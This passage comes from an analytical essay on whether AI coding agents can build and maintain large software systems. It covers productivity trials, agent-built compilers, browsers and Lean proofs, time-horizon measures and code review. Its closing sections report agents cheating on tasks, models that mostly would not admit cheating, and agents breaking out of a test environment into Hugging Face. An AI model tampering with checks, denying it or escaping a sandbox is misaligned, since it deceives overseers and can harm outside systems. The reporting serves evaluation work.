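Unreliable output is the cause most likely to have weakened since. Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable models could speed up the same developers on the same projects. In early 2025, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already often write the core of a change to some of these codebases, but they typically failed to meet important documentation, testing or style requirements.

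### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were already using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial covered 143 code repositories, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

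| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither result from late 2025 is statistically significant, and METR (2026) considers the data a poor guide to the true effect. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction.

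Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the other five. Using AI reduces the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25 percent. If the developer holds back four of the tasks that AI speeds up from the trial, the remaining six take 12 hours by hand and 11 with AI, so the trial would show a saving of only about 8 percent.

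METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the benefit, though it is unclear by how much. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), the blogger TFD reanalysed the published data and estimated that AI made tasks 6 percent faster overall. The gain was 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and the developer who benefited most was about 25 percent faster. If half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing, and the missing ones resembled those with the highest gains, TFD estimated that the overall gain would be about 20 percent. This is a rough guess that deliberately favours a large effect, but the tasks that developers held back could have had larger gains than any they submitted.

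Some developers also found it hard to say how many hours a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran, or used several agents at once.

The follow-up gives no sign that AI helps less in large projects. The new developers worked on a more varied set of projects, including smaller and newer ones, yet their estimated time saving was lower than the returning developers'. If project size were the main obstacle, their saving should have been higher. But the intervals for the two estimates overlap almost entirely, and the groups differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence against an effect of size.

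### More code without clearly more finished work

Time per task is only part of what a company cares about, because a finished change may still wait for review or never reach users. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed work through the whole process at 718 firms. Their data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' activity, and covered about 300 million events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, task progress and calendar entries. They used difference-in-differences to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all.

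| After adoption | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | No significant change | No significant change |

A task counted as finished once its code was in live use. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 percent in finished tasks, which is much less than the increase in the amount of code. Chen and Stratton also predicted how long each task would take an engineer, because a simple count would hide some of the gain if tasks had become larger. They found no change in the average predicted time.

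They attribute the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of pull requests for revision. The extra revisions could mean the code was worse, which would fit the rise in complexity among open-source projects that adopted AI. Reviewers may also have checked more carefully because they knew the colleague submitting the code had not written every line.

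A firm could instead use the gain to produce the same amount with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant fall in employment. At firms that adopted agents, their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total employment, but a fall of up to 13.8 percent in engineering jobs remains possible. Firms could therefore have used some of the gain to shrink their engineering teams without this showing up clearly in the data.

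The study probably understates how much agents help their heaviest users, because it dates adoption by firm and includes employees who hardly used the tools. Its data also end in March 2026, before the newest models were released. The study is indirect evidence about large codebases, because its results are averages across firms, and a firm with thousands of employees may have many small programs. The results therefore do not show whether the delay in review is worse in large systems.

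### How the rest of the work limits the gain

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the overall gain when only one part of a job becomes faster. If coding takes a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a change takes 100 hours, including 30 of coding and 20 of review. The table shows what happens if AI makes coding three times as fast, first with review time unchanged and then with review taking 50% longer.

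| Hours per finished change | Before AI | Faster coding | Faster coding, more review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Review | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Everything else | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Overall speed-up | 1 | 1.25 | 1.11 |

Tripling the speed of coding makes the whole job only a quarter faster, and the extra review takes up half of the 20 hours saved. If review took twice as long as before, the gain would disappear. Even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.43 times as fast with the old amount of review, and 1.25 times as fast with the larger amount.

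These hours are invented, but a 50 percent increase in review time is plausible. The average firm in Chen and Stratton's data opened roughly 23 percent more pull requests to finish the same amount of work. If each one also takes 22 percent longer to review, total review time rises by about 50 percent.

If coding is a smaller share of the work on large projects, as McConnell believes, Amdahl's law also gives an estimate of how much less AI would help there. Suppose coding takes 60 percent of the time on a 10,000-line system and 30 percent on a million-line one. Tripling coding speed makes the small project 1.67 times as fast and the large one 1.25 times. The large project's effort relative to the small one's then rises by a third. Because the systems differ a hundredfold in size, this adds about 0.06 to the scaling exponent b. By itself this is a modest disadvantage for large systems, and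 it would shrink if agents also took over some of the review, testing and planning.

In the firms Chen and Stratton studied, code rose by 30 percent but finished work rose by at most 12 percent. The law assumes that every piece of finished work needs a fixed amount of each activity, so the two should have risen together. Each finished task must have involved more code, or some of the extra code never reached users. People also change what they do when an activity takes less effort, for instance by writing a small program to check something they would once have left unchecked.

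### Faster work at AI companies

The largest reported increase in code comes from Anthropic, which makes AI coding tools. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research those eightfold lines represent. Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, by Amdahl's law. Since it rose eightfold, the mix of work must have changed. Kwa therefore used a standard formula from economics that lets people partly replace one kind of work with another:

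gain in output = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding)

With an eightfold increase and a share of one half, the gain is √8, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5, because AI may speed up unimportant code the most. The true gain could be smaller still if people use AI for programs they barely need. Kwa's examples include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. The gain could also be smaller if AI writes more lines for the same function. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded by a factor of 1.8, near the middle of that range, the gain is about 2. These are Kwa's personal estimates, and others at METR disagree with them.

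The same formula makes Chen and Stratton's result less surprising. If developers produce 30 percent more code and coding is 30 percent of the work, output would rise by about 8 percent, and their data are consistent with a rise of up to 12 percent. Firms could see little change in finished work even without a delay in review, although the longer reviews suggest that there is one.

METR published two further measurements in November 2026. One, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), describes a pilot in which everyone tried to make the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6 after about 4.4 hours, which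 makes them 1.8 times as fast.

This design avoids the problem that spoiled the follow-up trial, because nobody has to work without AI or gets to choose which tasks to submit. The pilot shows that the newer model was considerably more useful for this kind of work, but because it compares two models, it does not measure the gain over working without AI. The task was also very different from maintaining a large codebase. Participants worked on one script and could see immediately from its running time whether a change had helped. They did not have to avoid side effects in a million lines of existing code or satisfy the reviewers of a ten-year-old project.

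The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. METR spent 11 weeks on it, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

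Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Despite the redactions, METR could publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material.

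For large codebases, the assessment's more basic limitation is that it bases its estimate on how fast the models' scores rise. AP (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. But a company can double the rate at which scores rise by running better experiments, many of which may need only short scripts, while a change to its oldest and most tangled software takes as long as before. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers.

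## Have agents built large systems with little human help?

AI agents have built systems of 100,000 to 43 million lines in periods ranging from about a day to five months, with people writing little or none of the code. Most of these projects had a fixed goal and a program that could check progress towards it. Only OpenAI describes its system as having regular users. The figures in the table come from the systems' makers.

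| System | Lines | Time | Agents and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser (Cursor, January 2026) | Over 1 million | About a week | Hundreds of agents |
| C compiler (Anthropic, February 2026) | 100,000 | Two weeks | 16 agents, one researcher |
| In-house product (OpenAI, February 2026) | About 1 million | Five months | Agents directed by three engineers, later seven |
| Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic, September 2026) | 13 million | 11 days | Dozens of agents, one researcher |
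| The same proof again (Anthropic, November 2026) | About 1.9 million | 28.7 hours | 1,000 agents |
| Classification of finite simple groups (Axiom Math, October 2026) | 43.1 million | 24 days | Dozens of agents, a team of engineers and mathematicians |

### A C compiler

A C compiler suits agents well because C has a detailed standard and large existing test suites. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one that can compile Linux. No agent was in charge. Each claimed a task by creating a file named after it, did the work, merged it with the others' changes and started again in a new session. The nearly 2,000 sessions cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents per line of finished code.

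The compiler builds a working Linux kernel for three processor families and several widely used databases, and it passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites. Carlini made some of the design choices but spent most of the effort on the agents' working environment, finding test suites, writing scripts to build real programs and adding tests for mistakes the agents kept making. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini set up stricter automatic testing of every change.

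With hundreds of separate tests, each agent could work on a different failure. But the Linux kernel was a single huge test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's repairs.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A script compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, the script switched some of the selected files to GCC and tried again. Halving the number of possible files each time would find one bad file among 1,024 in ten builds. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those pairs took further work.

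The compiler was unfinished. It had no reliable assembler or linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a program that runs. It also relied on GCC for the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs, because the version it produced itself exceeded 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its programs were less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, with limited success, and found that new features and fixes often broke features that already worked.

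Opus 4.6 could therefore barely extend a 100,000-line system, even with excellent tests. This supports the view that agents struggle as software grows, but the limit depends on the model. The previous version, Opus 4.5, could not produce a compiler that handled any large real project. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed Opus 4.6's compiler. According to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner was generally impressed and called it a "competent textbook implementation", comparable to the work of a strong undergraduate team.

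### A web browser

Cursor, which makes the code editor, gave its agents a less clearly defined job. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports that when agents of equal status claimed tasks from a shared file, twenty of them did about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. Even after Cursor removed the waiting, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

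Carlini's agents also had equal status, but a list of failing tests gave them an obvious next task, which may be why they needed no manager. Cursor instead divided the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which completed them. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. Hundreds of workers then wrote over a million lines in about a week with few conflicts.

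Lin gives a screenshot but no test scores, so it is hard to tell how much of a browser those lines implement. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reprints an assessment by the programmer Simon Willison, who found that the browser displayed Google's homepage mostly correctly, but with unstyled buttons, a huge stray plus sign and a garbled name on the tab. Willison had predicted that by 2029 somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI, helped by the existing test suites for web standards. After seeing Cursor's browser, he thought that date might be three years too late.

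The agents used trillions of tokens. Lin doesn't give separate figures for each project, but if the browser took just one trillion, that is a million tokens per line, compared with about 21,000 for the compiler. Most of those tokens probably went to reading, but the gap suggests that the larger team duplicated or discarded a lot of work.

### A product with no hand-written code

OpenAI's project is the closest of these to ordinary software development, because its users kept asking for changes. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product that a small team began in August 2025 with a rule that nobody would write code by hand. Five months later it had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users inside OpenAI, some of them daily. OpenAI's Codex had written everything, including the tests and documentation.

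The engineers decided what to build, turned user feedback into precise requirements and checked the results. They could review pull requests but did not have to, and agents did most of the reviewing. The team merged about 1,500 pull requests, and the codebase grew by about 670 lines per pull request on average. At the reported rate of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer accounted for well over 2,000 new lines a day, too many to read closely.

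The engineers restricted how the parts of the product could connect instead of reading every line of code. Code in each area of the product had to belong to one of a fixed set of layers, from data definitions to the user interface, and could depend on other layers in only one direction. Automatic checks rejected any change that broke these rules and gave the agent an error message with instructions for fixing it. Lopopolo notes that teams usually wait until they have hundreds of engineers before adopting such a strict architecture.

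The code still deteriorated, because Codex copied whatever patterns it found, including bad ones. At first the team spent every Friday, a fifth of its working time, cleaning up. It then wrote its preferences down as rules and had agents regularly search for violations and propose small repairs, most of which a person could review in under a minute. The team's one large instruction file also went out of date quickly, so the team replaced it with a guide of about 100 lines that pointed to more detailed documents, and had an agent look for outdated ones.

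This is the best evidence that agents can keep extending a large system for real users, but it covers only five months at a company that sells the agent. Lopopolo says the team does not know how well the structure will work after several years, and he warns against expecting the same results elsewhere without a similar investment in tools.

The million-line count probably also overstates the product's size. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long. Three to seven engineers worked for five months, so ten times their effort is 12.5 to 29 person-years. At the COCOMO average for a million-line system, 2,000 lines per person-year, the code would have taken 500 person-years. At the COCOMO average for smaller systems, 29 person-years is enough for about 75,000 lines. Lopopolo's estimate may be too low, and good teams are much more productive than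 average, but people would probably have built the same product with far fewer lines.

### Computer-checked proofs

The largest systems that agents have built are mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected translating it into Lean to take years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London held a five-year grant for the job, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

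Claude agents did it in 11 days, Anthropic reported in September 2026. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of what was finished and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng and colleagues at Columbia University had designed. It maps each statement to the smaller statements its proof needs, so an agent can look up what is ready to work on. Peng, by then at Anthropic, also gave occasional brief instructions about which parts to do soon.

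The agents produced about 6 billion output tokens. These would cost about $240,000 at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million, listed in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That excludes the cost of the text the agents read.

Two months later, 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2 proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that they used a shared database and ordinary programming tools instead of Prove2Me, and that no researcher steered them. But they started with much of the plan, because Anthropic gave them the 60 statements to prove, the definitions they needed, a one-sentence outline and 47 results already proved in the first run. Their proof was a seventh as long as the first, so the 13 million lines are a poor guide to how hard the job was.

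Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups is longer than the Linux kernel. The classification is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and show the initial plan they gave the agents. The plan had 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

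The published mathematics contained errors. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) lists 34 noteworthy deviations that the team had to resolve. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which is true but whose published proof was wrong (Cook, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, 2026). With help from Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, the project found another route, which included a new theorem.

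Proofs are unusually easy to split into separate parts, because once Lean has accepted a theorem, anyone can use it without knowing how its proof works. Nothing else can depend on the details of the proof, so the theorem's statement is the complete and precise interface that Brooks thought programmers could not count on. Definitions are an exception, since a wrong definition can make a correct proof establish the wrong thing. The Fermat team therefore had a program confirm that its final statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

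Correct proofs can still be poorly organised. Buzzard described the Fermat proof as robust enough for others to build on. But in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that formalising everything as fast as possible could do lasting damage. In November Axiom released a 16-million-line library for algebraic geometry, which it describes as reusable in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*. This library will be a better test of maintenance than a single finished theorem, because other mathematicians can build on it while Lean and Mathlib continue to change.

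### Rebuilding video games

Decompilation means reconstructing a program's source code from the finished program. Hobbyists who do this for old games often aim for an exact match, where compiling the new source code with the original tools produces the same bytes as the original game. An agent can check for a match as often as needed without asking a person.

AI made reverse engineering video games so much easier that a leading community site for it decided to close in October 2026, as Koebler (2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. But many of the projects in the news build on five or six years of work by volunteers, with AI largely finishing the last part, according to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*.

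*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a project that began without an exact way to check the agents' work. In the first month, three agents rebuilt about 80 percent of a popular shooting game while a fourth reviewed their code. The game started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had used the wrong data types, invented some rules, left out others and replaced simple memory lookups with a far slower method.

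The reviewing agent missed many of these faults because nobody had defined what counted as correct. It also accepted the reasons other agents gave in their comments for a difference, instead of comparing the code with the original game. Heumann's team then automatically checked whether each rebuilt function matched the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that 83 percent of the functions in the game, *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* from 2009, now match byte for byte.

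### Does size matter if the check is good?

Across these projects, quality depended more on how the agents' work was checked than on the number of lines. The best evidence comes from changes within a single project. Heumann's agents seemed to make progress for weeks, and it took an exact check to expose the faults in their work. Carlini's agents could not fix the kernel in parallel until the check identified which files were at fault. Comparisons between projects are weaker evidence. The 43-million-line proof is complete, while the browser, about a fortieth of the size, had visible faults, but the proofs came from newer models and companies choose which experiments to publish.

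A perfect check is not enough, since the Fermat agents had Lean from the beginning and failed until they also had a reliable way to keep track of the work. The compiler is the clearest case in which a project's growth may itself have been the obstacle. Its tests could show that a repair had broken something, but the agents had to find a repair that passed every test at once, which gets harder as more parts of a program affect one another.

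The proofs also had goals that people could state briefly. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, so a mathematician can confirm that the agents proved the right thing without reading 13 million lines. A payroll system's requirements can't be summarized this way, because they include thousands of rules and exceptions that change every year. The Lean results show that agents can produce very large systems, but they are weak evidence about systems whose requirements are long, incomplete or still changing. OpenAI's product is one of these harder cases, and its engineers had to keep supplying requirements and rules.

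### Can rewriting replace maintenance?

If agents can write 100,000 lines for $20,000, a company might rewrite a system whenever it became hard to change, instead of paying for years of careful upkeep. Cunningham and Naur both recommended rewriting in some cases, before coding agents existed.

A simple model shows how often rewriting would pay. Suppose a rewrite costs R, the first change after it costs c, and each later change costs d more than the one before because the code gets messier. The average cost of each of n changes, including a share of the rewrite, is

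R/n + c + d × (n − 1)/2

The average time per change, including the rewrite, is lowest when the code is rewritten after about n = √(2R/d) changes, where R is the hours a rewrite takes and d is the hours each change adds to the next. If a rewrite takes 1,000 hours and each change adds three minutes (0.05 hours) to the next, the best interval is 200 changes. If AI cuts the rewrite to 10 hours, the best interval falls to 20 changes, though somebody still has to make the changes in between. If AI also cuts the extra three minutes a hundredfold, the best interval returns to 200. AI therefore favours more frequent rewrites only if it reduces rewriting time by a larger factor than it reduces the time each change adds to the next.

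A rewrite also requires finding out what the old system does. If that takes 500 of the 1,000 hours and AI eliminates only the other 500, the best interval between rewrites falls from 200 changes to 141.

If the old program still runs, it can supply much of this information. Developers can give the old and new versions the same input and compare the results, a method TechSpot suggests for both games and banks' overnight processing. But the comparison covers only the inputs they try. If the new version mishandles one transaction in 100,000, comparing 10,000 random transactions would miss the fault about 90 percent of the time. Comparing a million would almost certainly reveal it, unless the fault depends on something absent from the saved data, such as a leap day.

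Matching the old program's results also doesn't show which of its behaviours anybody wants. By Hyrum's Law, some users may depend on what the original programmers considered a mistake. Copying everything keeps the old faults, but leaving something out may break another company's software. A byte-for-byte reconstruction avoids this choice, but it produces readable source code for the old program, which then needs maintenance like any other.

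Most maintenance adds or adapts functions, and developers cannot check those changes against the old system. Once a new tax rule takes effect, for example, the old payroll program gives the wrong answer. An agent could rewrite the whole program in an hour, but someone would still have to interpret the rule and decide how it affects the existing exceptions.

In a three-week trial, Cursor's agents moved its product's interface from one programming framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The new code passed the company's automated tests, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review. This was a favourable case, because the original was available for comparison and its developers worked at the company. Larger migrations have probably become more practical since then. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations"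 before the model's release in November.

An agent has much less to work with in many old systems. A program for the US Treasury may run on machines that are hard to reproduce for testing, and few people can still explain its special cases. An agent can read the code and write tests that record what the program does now, which makes a later rewrite safer. But it often can't tell from the code why a rule exists or whether it still applies, and the reasons may not be written down anywhere else.

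## Which decisions still need skilled people?

Skilled people still make the decisions that no automatic check can settle, such as what a system should do and which risks are acceptable. A team may need a person because agents lack the ability or the information to decide well, or because somebody has to take responsibility for the outcome. Better models help mainly with ability. An excellent human programmer hired yesterday wouldn't know whether a 20-year-old payroll rule still applies, and an equally skilled agent may lack the same information.

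| Task | Main reason for needing a person | What would reduce the need |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the software should do | Information, responsibility | Access to the users and the organisation's policies |
| Choosing its structure | Ability | Models that can foresee costs months ahead |
| Designing the checks | Ability, information | Models that can tell a good test from a weak one |
| Reviewing changes | Ability, information | Written standards, and models that apply them reliably |
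| Understanding the system | Information, responsibility | Explanations that people can verify |
| Running it in production | Information, responsibility | Records of who uses what, and limits on agents' permissions |
| Answering for harm | Responsibility | A change in the law |

### How long a task can agents finish?

The best-known measure of agents' ability is METR's time horizon, which is usually the length of task that an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing. Task length here means the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that time for each task, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from it. emptysqua.re gives the example of speeding up a Python program with a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. An agent with an eight-hour horizon would succeed at such tasks about half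 the time, even if each attempt took it only minutes.

With t for the human time and H for the 50 percent horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

where k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose k is 1 and H is 40 hours, a working week. The agent then succeeds 80 percent of the time on ten-hour tasks, but reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about 24 minutes. A week-long horizon therefore does not mean that a team can hand over a week's work and expect it to be right.

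Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase per year. In METR's original data, for 2019 to 2025, the length doubled about every seven months, or a little more than tripled each year.

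The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Most human times in the new set are also estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Horizons also depend on the analysis, and those of recent models fell by up to 20 percent when METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March.

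*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that if the human times were consistently too long or too short by the typical difference between testers, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. An estimated 40-hour horizon could really be 17 or 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, which would distort the trend as well as the horizons.

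Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human testers are a small, biased sample of METR's peers. The measure also concerns task length, so it gives no direct evidence about codebase size or a long series of changes to the same codebase.

### Do the results carry over to real work?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimates that the time horizon, the length of task AI can complete with 80 percent success, is about 9 minutes for employees' real tasks at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The corresponding projections are about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

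The 80 percent threshold probably exaggerates the gap. If a quarter of employees' requests are impossible or leave out essential information, no agent can complete 80 percent of them, however short the tasks are. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). With k at 1, an agent that succeeds on 80 percent of 16-minute tasks would complete only 26 percent of three-hour ones. If the two OpenAI figures describe similar work, the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, and many failures must have causes other than length.

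How well agents perform depends heavily on the type of work. The same agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in the software that runs finished models. This contrast is more useful to a team than a single horizon because it shows that an agent can be reliable at one job and poor at another in the same company.

### Judgement without quick feedback

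METR's update also included tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), is that developers have improved models at coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

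The models are improving at judgement too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation task, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR has only a few such tasks, so nobody can calculate a reliable doubling time for judgement the way they can for task length.

Designing an evaluation is similar to designing software tests, since both require deciding what would count as good evidence. Scoring philosophical arguments is much less like software maintenance, so poor results there are only weak evidence about code.

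### Deciding what to build and how to divide it

People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). They keep these decisions even though OpenAI has strong reasons to hand them to agents, and its top researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on computing for agents. The agents carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is how one company divides the work, and it does not prove that agents would make worse decisions.

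Ordinary software is often difficult to build because the request leaves things out. Suppose a company asks for a feature that lets managers approve expenses. Somebody has to decide whether managers may approve their own claims, and who takes over when a manager is on leave. A good agent can list these questions and suggest sensible answers, and it may find some answers in the company's written policies. The company has to decide the rest, since greater programming skill would not reveal what it wants.

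Choosing the structure depends more on ability, but the results take a long time to appear. Two designs may pass the same tests today, yet one may take three times as much work to change next year. To reward the better design, a training exercise would have to include that later work. Benchmarks in which agents extend their own programs show that developers could build such exercises, so slow feedback makes this judgement harder to train, but not impossible.

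For now, people can turn part of their judgement into rules. OpenAI's engineers, for example, set a fixed order for the layers of their product and had automatic checks reject code that broke it. Such rules apply one expert's decision to thousands of changes, but as the product grows, somebody still has to notice when the rules no longer suit it.

### Why passing the tests is not enough

OpenAI points out that tests from open-source projects can reject correct solutions, and they can also accept wrong code. For example, if the tests for a tax function cover only three incomes, a program that stores those three answers and returns zero for every other income will pass.

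An agent that writes its own tests can repeat its misunderstanding in them. If a discount is for customers over 65 and the agent reads this as "65 or over", the code will give the discount to a customer who is exactly 65, and the test will treat that as correct. The test will pass, and more tests based on the same reading won't reveal the mistake. Someone who knows the rule has to supply the right answer for that customer.

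Some agents also cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes its 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The table shows results for six of the 20 models, including those with the lowest and highest cheating rates. The results come from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

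| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

If these rates applied to 1,000 ordinary code changes, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on 8 of them, Claude Fable 5.2 on 41 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 628. The real numbers could be very different, because Gray Swan wrote its scenarios to detect cheating and many everyday tasks offer no tempting shortcut. The ranking is still useful to a team choosing a model, and the low rates of the top-ranked models show that agents can be capable without cheating often.

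Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor safeguard. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. Cheating can also do damage outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

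### Would maintainers accept the code?

Code that passes its tests without cheating may still not be good enough to merge. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three established Python projects to review 296 changes that agents had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that their projects had accepted. They did not know who had written each change.

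The agents passed the automatic tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 56 percent. METR's figures imply that the maintainers would have merged about 21 percent of all the attempts, or about 37 percent of those that passed. The maintainers would have merged only 68 percent of the changes written by humans, so some of the rejections reflect differences of opinion between maintainers. After adjusting for this, METR concludes that roughly half of the changes that passed would not be merged.

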